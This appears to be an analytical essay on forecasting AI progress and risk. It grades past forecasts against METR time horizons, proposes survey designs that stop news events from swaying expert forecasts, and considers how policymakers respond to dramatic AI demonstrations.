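Researchers who forecast the length of tasks AI can do without writing out its reasoning have missed by even more. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted a 50% horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably 15 to 40 minutes, roughly the level they had not expected for several more years.

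ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed METR's doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Forecasts of how fast the horizons grow can therefore be scored more reliably than forecasts of how long they will be, which affects how much we should read into these misses.

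Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. So extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The recent gains are all in the harder range, so the ease of progress on shorter tasks does not explain why some forecasters missed them.

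### Grading *AI 2027*

The best-known fast forecast, *AI 2027*, has so far proved somewhat too fast. To grade it, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how quickly quantities such as revenue grew in reality and in the scenario. If companies took eight months to reach a level of revenue that the scenario reached in six, reality moved at 75% of the scenario's pace. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised that to 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures are counted and how they are combined. At 75%, AI that a company would prefer to its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

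The range depends on the forecasters' judgments about their own work. For example, the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, so the model was about right. But the curve they had published contained an error, and the time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times that curve's pace, so readers who relied on it got a forecast that was much too fast.

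The scenario was also wrong about people and governments. Its biggest error, which AI Digest's respondents also made, was expecting the public to pay more attention to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. By contrast, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

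A pace of 75% doesn't mean that the authors' own median dates, which were later than the scenario's, were too early.

In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on one measure. They calculated that it was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. They based this on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This single estimate is a poor reason to replace a grade that combines many measures.

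Other errors on the fast side have been fairly small. ryan_greenblatt had thought AI might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached only about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is roughly right, AI passed eight hours by February 2026, so that very fast scenario was only about six months early.

### Do past underestimates justify the jumps?

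AI has progressed faster than most of these forecasts predicted, including several made after dramatic advances. This record suggests that experts were right to move their AGI dates earlier after ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish that thirteen years was the right amount. For example, if the evidence in 2023 supported a date of 2052, the old forecast of 2060 was too late, but moving it to 2047 was still an overreaction.

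The choice of questions also affects whether forecasts prove too fast or too slow. People who write forecasting questions need results they can score, so they favour tasks with checkable answers, and AI has improved fastest at those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published in November, included tasks requiring judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If LEAP had also asked about these tasks, its members might have overestimated progress on some of them.

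Accurate benchmark forecasts are also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, but his disagreement with Lifland is largely about what benchmark scores mean rather than how fast they will rise. If both predict the same score, the result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot settle their dispute.

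Naam argues mainly that benchmark results badly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark estimates at 80% reliability were 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for Google. By his estimate, AI at OpenAI could reliably handle only about 12 minutes of real research work. He also found that this horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

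The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because tasks that nobody could complete as requested make an 80% threshold much harder to reach. If 15% of requests were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But impossible tasks would not explain slow growth unless they became more common. Naam's figures are a good reason not to predict an earlier date for AGI just because progress on a benchmark was faster than forecast.

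Revenue is evidence that rapid progress is not confined to benchmarks. If it were, we would expect forecasters to have overestimated revenue, because companies pay for AI that they find useful. Forecasters in the 2025 survey instead underestimated revenue by almost half, and it exceeded their forecasts by more than any benchmark did. Revenue is an imperfect measure, though, since customers may buy a product out of enthusiasm or use it for simple work.

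None of this can validate a risk estimate. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk, so we can't use that accuracy to identify the better risk forecasters. Waiting will not help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so someone who had trusted them equally should raise their confidence in the first from 50% to about 52%.

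Forecasts about dangerous abilities are easier to score. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. A high rating meant that a model could meaningfully help a person with basic training create such a threat. The median respondent gave this increase a 30% chance, and OpenAI made it. In the same year, respondents gave 60% and 65% chances to increases from low to medium in cybersecurity and model autonomy, and both ratings rose. But these ratings are a company's judgments of what its models could help someone do. They give little information about how likely anyone is to do it or whether safeguards would stop them, and the chance of catastrophe depends on both.

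## How to elicit forecasts that the week's news does not sway

Survey designers can't keep experts away from AI news, and shouldn't want to, because some of it is good evidence. Their aim is to find out how far the news moved each forecast, and whether the experts would have endorsed a move that large when calm. They also have to deal with question wording, which can shift forecasts as much as any AI release seems to have done.

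### Wording effects as large as the news

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of two versions of its question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One version asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other asked for the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. So whether researchers as a group thought HLMI more likely than not within 20 years depended on which version they received. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

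Nobody knows which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts weights the two equally, so the way the question is asked still affects each forecast but not the comparison between surveys. If the 2023 survey had asked only for years, its 50% date would have been 17 years away instead of 24, and readers would have attributed that seven-year difference to ChatGPT when it came from the questionnaire.

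Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison in 2019 and wrote that asking for years gave timelines 57% shorter, but their regression implies about 43%. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of years was −0.57, and e^−0.57 is about 0.57, so the timelines were 57% as long. For example, a wait of 40 years would become 23. They also warn that the result would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons, but AI Impacts has found an effect in the same direction in all three of its surveys.

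The 69-year gap between the forecast dates for AI doing all tasks and all occupations may also come partly from the questionnaire. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that answering these questions may have changed people's expectations. If so, a few survey questions swayed forecasts by bringing one kind of example to mind, as people suspect demonstrations do. Other possible reasons are that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that some respondents took the question about occupations to be about adoption.

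Risk estimates can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When people answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

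### How a share of panelists became a probability

Researchers can also misreport a question after people have answered it. The first LEAP survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

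An expert's own probability of rapid progress can be very different from the share of panelists she expects to choose it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks that 80% of panelists would recognise it if it came, and that 15% would choose it even if it didn't. She should answer 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%, which is more than twice her own probability. If a demonstration then excites her colleagues but not her, she might raise the 15% to 25%. Her answer would rise to about 31% even though her view of AI hasn't changed, because the question partly measures what she thinks will impress other experts.

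Readers pointed out the problem on an online forum in November 2025. One superforecaster on the panel admitted he had answered as if the question asked for his own probability. Others probably did the same, so the published average mixes answers to different questions, and no correction can separate them. By early December the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed to make clear that panelists were choosing the best match among three scenarios, so someone who expects almost no progress still has to pick the slow one, in which AI can do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs.

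The institute had good reason to ask about panelists, because it wanted to score the forecasts in 2030 and "rapid progress" can't be scored unless somebody judges whether it happened. The remedy is to ask two questions, one for the expert's own probability and one for the panel's verdict, and to print the exact wording beside every published number, since summaries often omit it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly argues that the institute's blog post on LEAP's fifth wave left out nuance that was in the full report.

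### Fixed questions and a fixed panel

The designer should start by keeping the wording, definitions, question order and answer scale the same across surveys, because a change in any of these can look like a change of opinion. But unchanged questions get out of date. For example, AI Impacts has kept every task from its 2016 survey, including some that AI could arguably do already.

When a definition has to change, survey designers can randomly assign half the respondents to the old version and half to the new one for one round. The difference between the halves then measures the effect of the new wording. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues instead gave a new definition of human-level AI to new respondents and kept the old one for people from the 2016 survey. This let them compare forecasts over time, but any difference between the two groups could come from either the people or the definition.

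The next step is to survey the same people again on dates set long in advance. Researchers who launch a survey because everyone is talking about a new model will measure opinion when excitement is highest. A panel also shows changes that an average can hide. Experts' average rating of AI's impact barely rose between LEAP's first and eighth waves, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level of impact rose from 38% to 53%.

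Panels are hard to maintain because people drop out, as most of Zhang and colleagues' respondents did within three years, and those who stay may be the ones most interested in AI. Paying participants and keeping surveys short help to retain them. A monthly panel could repeat the same five questions every quarter and keep most of its space for new ones.

### Before and after a release

Survey software can easily record when each person answers, and the designer should publish forecasts grouped by when they were submitted. METR's result for Mythos Preview came out three days before LEAP's eighth wave closed, and grouping the forecasts this way could have shown whether the result changed anyone's forecast.

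A survey designer can divide the panel into random batches and invite one batch each week, with a few days to reply. The batches before and after any news event should then contain similar people. Recording when each person answers doesn't ensure this, because people who answer in the last three days of a survey may be busier or less keen than those who answer at once. Batching makes the survey take longer, and each batch is small.

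Comparing weekly batches can reveal a jump in forecasts but not whether it lasts. To test that, the designer can define in advance what counts as a major release and, when one happens, randomly assign half the panel to answer within three days and the other half eight weeks later. If forecasts are up by eight points in the immediate group but only three in the delayed group, more than half of the reaction has faded.

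People in the delayed group give their first forecast after eight weeks, so they have no earlier answer to stick to. If everyone were asked both immediately and eight weeks later, someone who wrote down 45% in the excitement of the first week may repeat it to look consistent. The designer can also ask the immediate group again after eight weeks to see how much an earlier answer affects the later one.

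A lot of new evidence can arrive in eight weeks, so a fall in forecasts after one release proves little. Over many releases, though, later good and bad news should roughly cancel out. It would be hard to explain by bad news alone if forecasts fell back after eight releases out of ten.

If risk estimates were as spread out as those in Kauk's reanalysis, this experiment would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The groups together would include roughly twice as many experts as LEAP has. Comparing each person's answer with their own earlier forecast would reduce the number needed to about 130 per group, if the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8.

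### What to show people and what to ask them

After a big release, people who answer from memory will draw on that release because it is what comes to mind. The designer can first show them the longer record, such as how a benchmark score has changed over several years and how earlier forecasts of it turned out. Recent news should come afterwards, with a date on every figure.

The designer's choice of which past data to show forecasters can steer their answers. For instance, showing LEAP's experts only the long-run trend in METR's time horizon, and not the faster trend since 2024, would have reinforced their underestimate for the end of 2026. Showing both trends is better, and showing them to only a random half of the panel at first lets the designer measure how much the display changes people's forecasts.

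After a demonstration, the survey should ask for a new probability and for the two probabilities that make up the likelihood ratio, since most people will find these easier to give than the ratio itself. Suppose a forecaster goes from 20% to 45% but gives answers that imply a ratio of 1.5. That ratio would raise the forecast only to 27%, and reaching 45% would take a ratio of 3.3. The survey can show the forecaster this mismatch and let them change whichever number they think is wrong.

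Some people will work backwards from the probability they want, so the ratio questions should come first. Asking for a short written reason is a further check, because it can show that someone has counted the same evidence twice or is reacting to something else. But reading the reasons is a lot of work. LEAP's panelists wrote 1.7 million words in their first three surveys.

The last routine step is to score every forecast that comes due and tell the forecasters how they did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from LEAP's fourth wave, which closed in December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

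Scores like this need careful reading. A reader noted that 33% meant only five correct answers out of 15, and that four earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them. Scoring forecasts also takes time. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could use only 38 questions almost three years after the tournament ended.

### Promises made before the news

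The most useful safeguard is the conditional forecast, a probability that someone gives on the assumption that a stated event happens. Asking for it ahead of the event shows how much the forecaster thinks the news should change their estimate, before any excitement can influence them. If the event happens, anyone can compare the expected update with the actual one.

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do by early 2026. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists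 on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

The experts had said in advance that they should multiply their estimate by five if AI matched the virologists, and most of them thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the virologists in April 2025.

Weak evidence suggests that experts did not raise their forecasts as they had said they would. Later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, the institute surveyed another 77 forecasters about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline and far below 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the second survey had a different mix of participants, some of whom may not have heard about o3's result. Others may have had good reasons to discount it, such as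 new safeguards.

The second survey was a better test of whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. It accompanied a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use AI models. Before the results came out, the forecasters predicted them and recorded how different results would change their estimates of the risk of an outbreak.

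| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the trial, AI helped novices much less than people expected. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and gave their risk estimates again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A drop makes sense, and a small one may be reasonable, because about four novices succeeded with AI and five without, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the trial, also warns against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

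Forecasters saw each other's predictions as well as the trial results before answering again, so some may have been following the group. A designer should show the results first, collect the new forecasts, and only then reveal other people's predictions. The designer should also compare each person's new forecast with the change that person had promised, because in a median one person's overreaction can cancel out another's failure to react.

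### Comparing a promise with what happened

Suppose that a survey asks in January about AI completing month-long software projects without help. A forecaster gives a 30% chance of this happening by the end of June. The designer then collects these forecasts of AGI by 2035:

| When the forecaster answers | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| January, if AI completes such projects by June | 50% |
| January, if it doesn't | 30% |
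| January, overall | 36% |
| June, in the week AI completes one | 62% |
| August, after a quiet summer | 52% |

The January answers are consistent, since 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% is 36%. If the forecaster had said 45% overall, the designer could have pointed out the contradiction immediately.

In June the forecaster gave 62%, 12 points above the 50% they had promised. They might explain that a second company had sharply reduced the cost of training AI in April, and that they gave this news a likelihood ratio of 1.3. That would justify about 57%, leaving five points unexplained. By August most of the excess was gone, though no new evidence against AGI had appeared, so at least part of it was probably excitement.

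The January answers are just as useful if June passes without a success. The forecaster said they would drop to 30% in that case, so if they drop only to 35%, they are keeping most of their optimism after a failure.

A forecaster who departs from an earlier conditional forecast may be right to do so. Carlsmith argued that people judge distant possibilities without really imagining them, and a conditional forecast is that kind of judgment. The forecaster may have learned in June that 50% had been too low. It is therefore best to treat the conditional forecast as the default and ask for a reason for any departure from it. Later scores on questions that have resolved can show whether a forecaster's conditional forecasts or their reactions are more reliable.

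Conditional forecasts also only work if somebody has written the right question before the event. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. If LEAP had also asked how their AGI forecasts would change if this happened by 2027, the answers would have been ready when the Riemann proof appeared. Designers can't foresee every surprise, so they should define conditions broadly, for instance as the solution of any Millennium Prize Problem rather than a particular one. Broad conditions are less exact, because a proof would count whether the AI had a lot of human help or none.

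Each condition adds questions, and respondents get tired. AI Impacts kept its survey short by giving each respondent only four of its 39 tasks. A survey designer can likewise give each respondent a random subset of the conditions.

### Separating speed from consequences

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used conditional forecasts to find out what experts disagree about. Economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public gave an overall forecast of variables such as economic growth. They also gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and a separate forecast for each case.

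On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. If progress was rapid, they expected annual growth of 3.5%. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long run concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

The same design can show which part of a forecast a demonstration has changed. Suppose an economist expects growth of 1.8% if AI progress is slow, 2.4% if it is moderate and 3.5% if it is rapid, with probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%. The overall forecast should be about 2.3%. A striking mathematical proof then persuades the economist to double the probability of rapid progress to 30% and cut that of slow progress to 25%, which should raise the overall forecast to about 2.6%. If the economist says 3.2%, they must also have changed their mind about how AI progress affects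 growth, even though a proof provides very little evidence about that.

To study risk, the designer can ask for the probability of a catastrophe instead of growth, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in LEAP's ninth wave. Using three scenarios triples the number of forecasts each person has to make, so this method suits a few important questions better than a whole survey.

Sarma and colleagues recommend making forecasts conditional on decisions too, for example by asking how a timeline would change under a different investment policy. The biorisk study did this for safeguards. Its median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

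### When waiting does harm

Some of these steps delay the answer, which is useful only if the excitement fades before the answer is needed. When o3 matched the virologists, waiting would not have made the result any clearer. A designer who distrusted the excitement and left the question for the next annual survey would have reported a risk estimate based on a false belief about what AI could do.

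Smoothing also delays the response to real evidence. Suppose a panel answers every quarter, and the organisers publish the average of the last four surveys so that no single week has too much influence. If real evidence raises the forecast from 20% to 40% and keeps it there, the published figures will be 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. Readers won't see the full change until nine months after the panel first reported it.

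Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several indicators in real time. LEAP's forecast for the programming benchmark supports their argument, because an AI system had already reached the experts' median for 2030 by the time the institute published it.

Organisers should therefore never wait for the delayed half of a panel before publishing the immediate half's forecast. They can publish it within days, labelled as provisional, alongside the promised update. If the two agree, there is no reason to wait for the delayed forecast. If the immediate forecast is much higher, the difference rests on something the forecasters did not anticipate, and the delayed forecast will show whether the difference lasted.

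### What nobody has tried yet

Researchers have already used several of these steps on AI forecasts. AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues randomised the wording of their questions, LEAP asked its panel the same question again, and the Forecasting Research Institute has scored forecasts that came due. For AI forecasts, no one appears to have tested randomly delaying some answers after a release, randomly showing people long-run trends, or asking for likelihood ratios. These steps make sense in theory, but any could fail in practice. Asking for a likelihood ratio, for example, might mainly teach people to defend a jump in their forecast in more technical language.

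Conditional forecasts have been partly tested, but only with a sober trial result that most people found disappointing. We don't yet know whether forecasters would update as they said they would after a spectacular result. Parry and colleagues could test this, because their forecasters also considered a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer AI. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the repeat took place in 2026. If 25% succeeded, against 5% without AI, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%, up from 0.3%. If a repeat produces a result like that, the researchers can ask the same people again and compare their new forecasts with the 0.7%.

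## How much attention policymakers should give a demonstration

A policymaker can learn from a well-designed survey how far a demonstration moved expert opinion. Deciding how to respond is a separate problem, because political support for new laws rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. A government may have its best chance to pass a law while the public is alarmed, but if it acts only then, it may act on the wrong danger.

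### How public attention rises and falls

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first only some experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which also becomes confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. Enthusiasm drops as people realise that a solution would be expensive and would take something from those who benefit from the status quo. Some people get discouraged, others get bored, and attention moves to another issue. Interest then returns only occasionally, but the agencies and programmes founded when interest was highest almost always survive.

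Downs thought this happens mainly to problems that hurt a minority, that stem from arrangements benefiting many or powerful people, and that aren't exciting in themselves. AI arguably fits the first two conditions so far, but it fits the third badly because a new demonstration appears every few weeks. Downs also thought that conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. The opposite may be true of AI, because the systems keep improving while public attention fades.

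Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested part of Downs's theory using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, during or just after the peak in public concern. In five areas with data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Some of that difference may come from unequal periods, since their 1930s begin in 1933 and their 1970s run to mid-1982. Still, the pattern supports Downs's claim that a burst of attention can have lasting effects.

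Sudden, rare and harmful events, which political scientists call "focusing events", do not always lead to new laws. Their effects vary over time and across policy areas (Birkland and Schwaeble, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, 2019). In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compares the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The spill did highly visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The nuclear accident changed policy less, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarized.

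A mathematical proof is sudden and rare, but it harms nobody, so it isn't a focusing event in this sense. Any danger it might indicate is as hard to see as radiation, so Three Mile Island is the closer comparison.

### Voters reward rescue more than preparation

Even when a disaster leads to spending, the money may be spent on the wrong things. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. The president's party gained about one vote for every additional $27,000 of relief spending, but voters did not reward spending on preparedness.

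Preparedness was nevertheless the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra dollar spent on it prevented about $7.37 of damage within a four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run. The $7.37 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $1.60 to $13, but even $1.60 would be a good return. The next dollar would probably achieve less than the average one, because governments may fund the most urgent projects first.

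Healy and Malhotra also found that when disaster damage in a county rose, federal relief spending rose with it, but federal preparedness spending did not increase significantly. Households, by contrast, buy more flood insurance after a flood.

Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, not to shared benefits such as clearing debris. This is a bad sign for public funding of AI testing, which benefits everyone a little and has no visible result when it works. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a more hopeful study, which found that voters opposed preparedness less because they lacked experience with disasters than because they didn't know its advantages over relief. If the same is true of AI, explaining what testing can prevent would win more support for it than another frightening demonstration.

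### Attention to AI since ChatGPT

Legislators began paying far more attention to AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most of the figures below come from *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The count of mentions comes from HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
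|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 |
| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 |
| US federal regulations on AI | 1 in 2016 | 58 in 2025 |
| Mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislatures | About 200 in 2016 | 1,557 in 2023, 1,889 in 2024 |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in one year, fell in 2024, and rose again in 2025, when it was still more than five times the 2022 figure. Attention has therefore fallen from its peak but remains above its starting level, much as Peters and Hogwood would predict. The drop doesn't show that an overreaction was fading, because nobody knows how many witnesses the evidence justified.

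Counts like these measure regulatory activity rather than caution. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58 federal regulations, including an order to dismantle rules it saw as obstacles to innovation.

Governments have since changed, delayed or revoked some of the institutions and rules they created around the 2023 peak. The United States and Britain set up the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, after an international summit on AI safety, and other countries pledged to follow. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Peters and Hogwood found that governments usually go on to replace or reshape the bodies they create. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced models to report to the government, but his successor revoked it in January 2025. Colorado passed one of the first state laws against discrimination by algorithms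 in May 2024, then postponed its main deadlines to mid-2026 to consider revisions. The delay resembles the stage in Downs's cycle when people discover the costs.

Public opinion has hardly changed by comparison. For *Most Important Problem*, Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. The share who named the advancement of computers or technology was 1% in April 2026, below 0.5% from May to July, and 1% again from August. Gallup (2026) interviewed about 1,200 people in July, so a couple of answers could change one of these figures to the other. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership, and 12% named immigration.

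Kokotajlo and Lifland say the biggest predictive error in *AI 2027* was about public attention, but they now wonder whether they picked a bad measure. They think AI is much more salient than it was a year ago, even though the survey they used shows no increase. That's plausible, because someone can think about AI every day and still consider the cost of living a bigger problem. But the ranking matters to a politician deciding what to campaign on. Congress seems to have reacted to ChatGPT without much pressure from voters, so its attention depends heavily on who gets to speak to it. Industry's share of hearing witnesses rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the current Congress, while academics' share fell from 26% to 15%.

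### A withheld model and an export order

An episode in 2026 shows how quickly a government can act on AI. That spring, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public, and on May 8 METR published its record time-horizon estimate for a preview version.

From May 19 to June 10, members of the LEAP panel forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Those who expected a restriction early took Anthropic's decision as a sign that models had become dangerous. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

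On June 12, two days after the survey closed and five weeks after METR's estimate, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as the event the panel had forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models.

The order of events doesn't prove that the Mythos results led to the directive. But the directive illustrates how governments in a hurry use the powers they already have, whether or not those powers fit the danger. Officials used export controls, which are designed to keep technology away from foreigners. These controls do nothing about an American who misuses a model, or about a model that its own developer can't control.

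There is little sign that the episode caught the public's attention. Gallup's figure stayed below 0.5% in May, June and July. Campaigners remained active, though, and on November 21 protesters marched through London calling for tighter regulation. They must have begun organising the march before the Riemann proof, which came only the day before. The yearly counts of hearings and laws will not show how long officials stayed interested, because the 2026 total will combine responses to Mythos with responses to the autumn's mathematics.

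### Will there be an alarm that everyone accepts?

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against some people's hope that a sufficiently striking demonstration will eventually settle the matter and make governments act together. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. When participants were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. Only 10% of participants reported it when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

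Yudkowsky argues that smoke is already evidence of fire, and that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know that leaving the building won't look foolish. He expected plenty of signs that AGI was approaching but no equivalent of the alarm, with respected people still saying AGI was decades away until very shortly before it arrived.

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace questioned whether people need an alarm. She doubted that embarrassment explains as much inaction as Yudkowsky suggested, and thought people could respond to evidence as it builds up and make it easier for each other to do so. Climate policy, for example, has developed over decades as measurements accumulated, with no single day on which everyone agreed to start.

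The Riemann proof is a good test of Yudkowsky's claim because, as he says, people had named it for decades as the warning sign. The proof did not produce agreement. Ten days earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had explained why success on checkable problems need not carry over to other work. The loudest public reaction was the panic over bank encryption that Raw Story described, but the proof does not endanger bank encryption.

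Grace's position also has some support, since states passed 150 AI laws in 2025 without any agreed alarm. That doesn't show that the laws address the most serious dangers, and many concern narrower subjects such as companion chatbots and deepfakes.

### Is a shock the only time to legislate?

People who want governments to act at these moments argue that serious laws pass at no other time. The oil spill legislation had been stuck for fourteen years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) sets out the well-known theory that a new policy needs a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics. A major event can get the problem recognised and sometimes make the politics favourable. On this view, a policymaker who waits for the excitement to pass will have a more accurate forecast but won't have the votes to pass a law.

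"At no other time" is too strong for AI. The previous edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 49 AI laws passed by state legislatures in 2023 and 131 in 2024, the year congressional attention dropped. Some of those bills probably began in the excitement of 2023, so the shock may have started a process that took a year or more to finish. Even that would be much longer than a window that closes within weeks.

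Critics have two main objections to legislating during a spike in attention. One is that the rules will be tailored to the latest event. A law passed in the week of the Riemann proof might have restricted AI that does mathematics, or ordered banks to replace encryption that nobody had broken. The other objection is that companies decide what to demonstrate and when. A company can time an impressive result to suit its fundraising or a vote in Congress, and keep quiet about a worrying one. When a company withholds a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being careful, advertising, or both.

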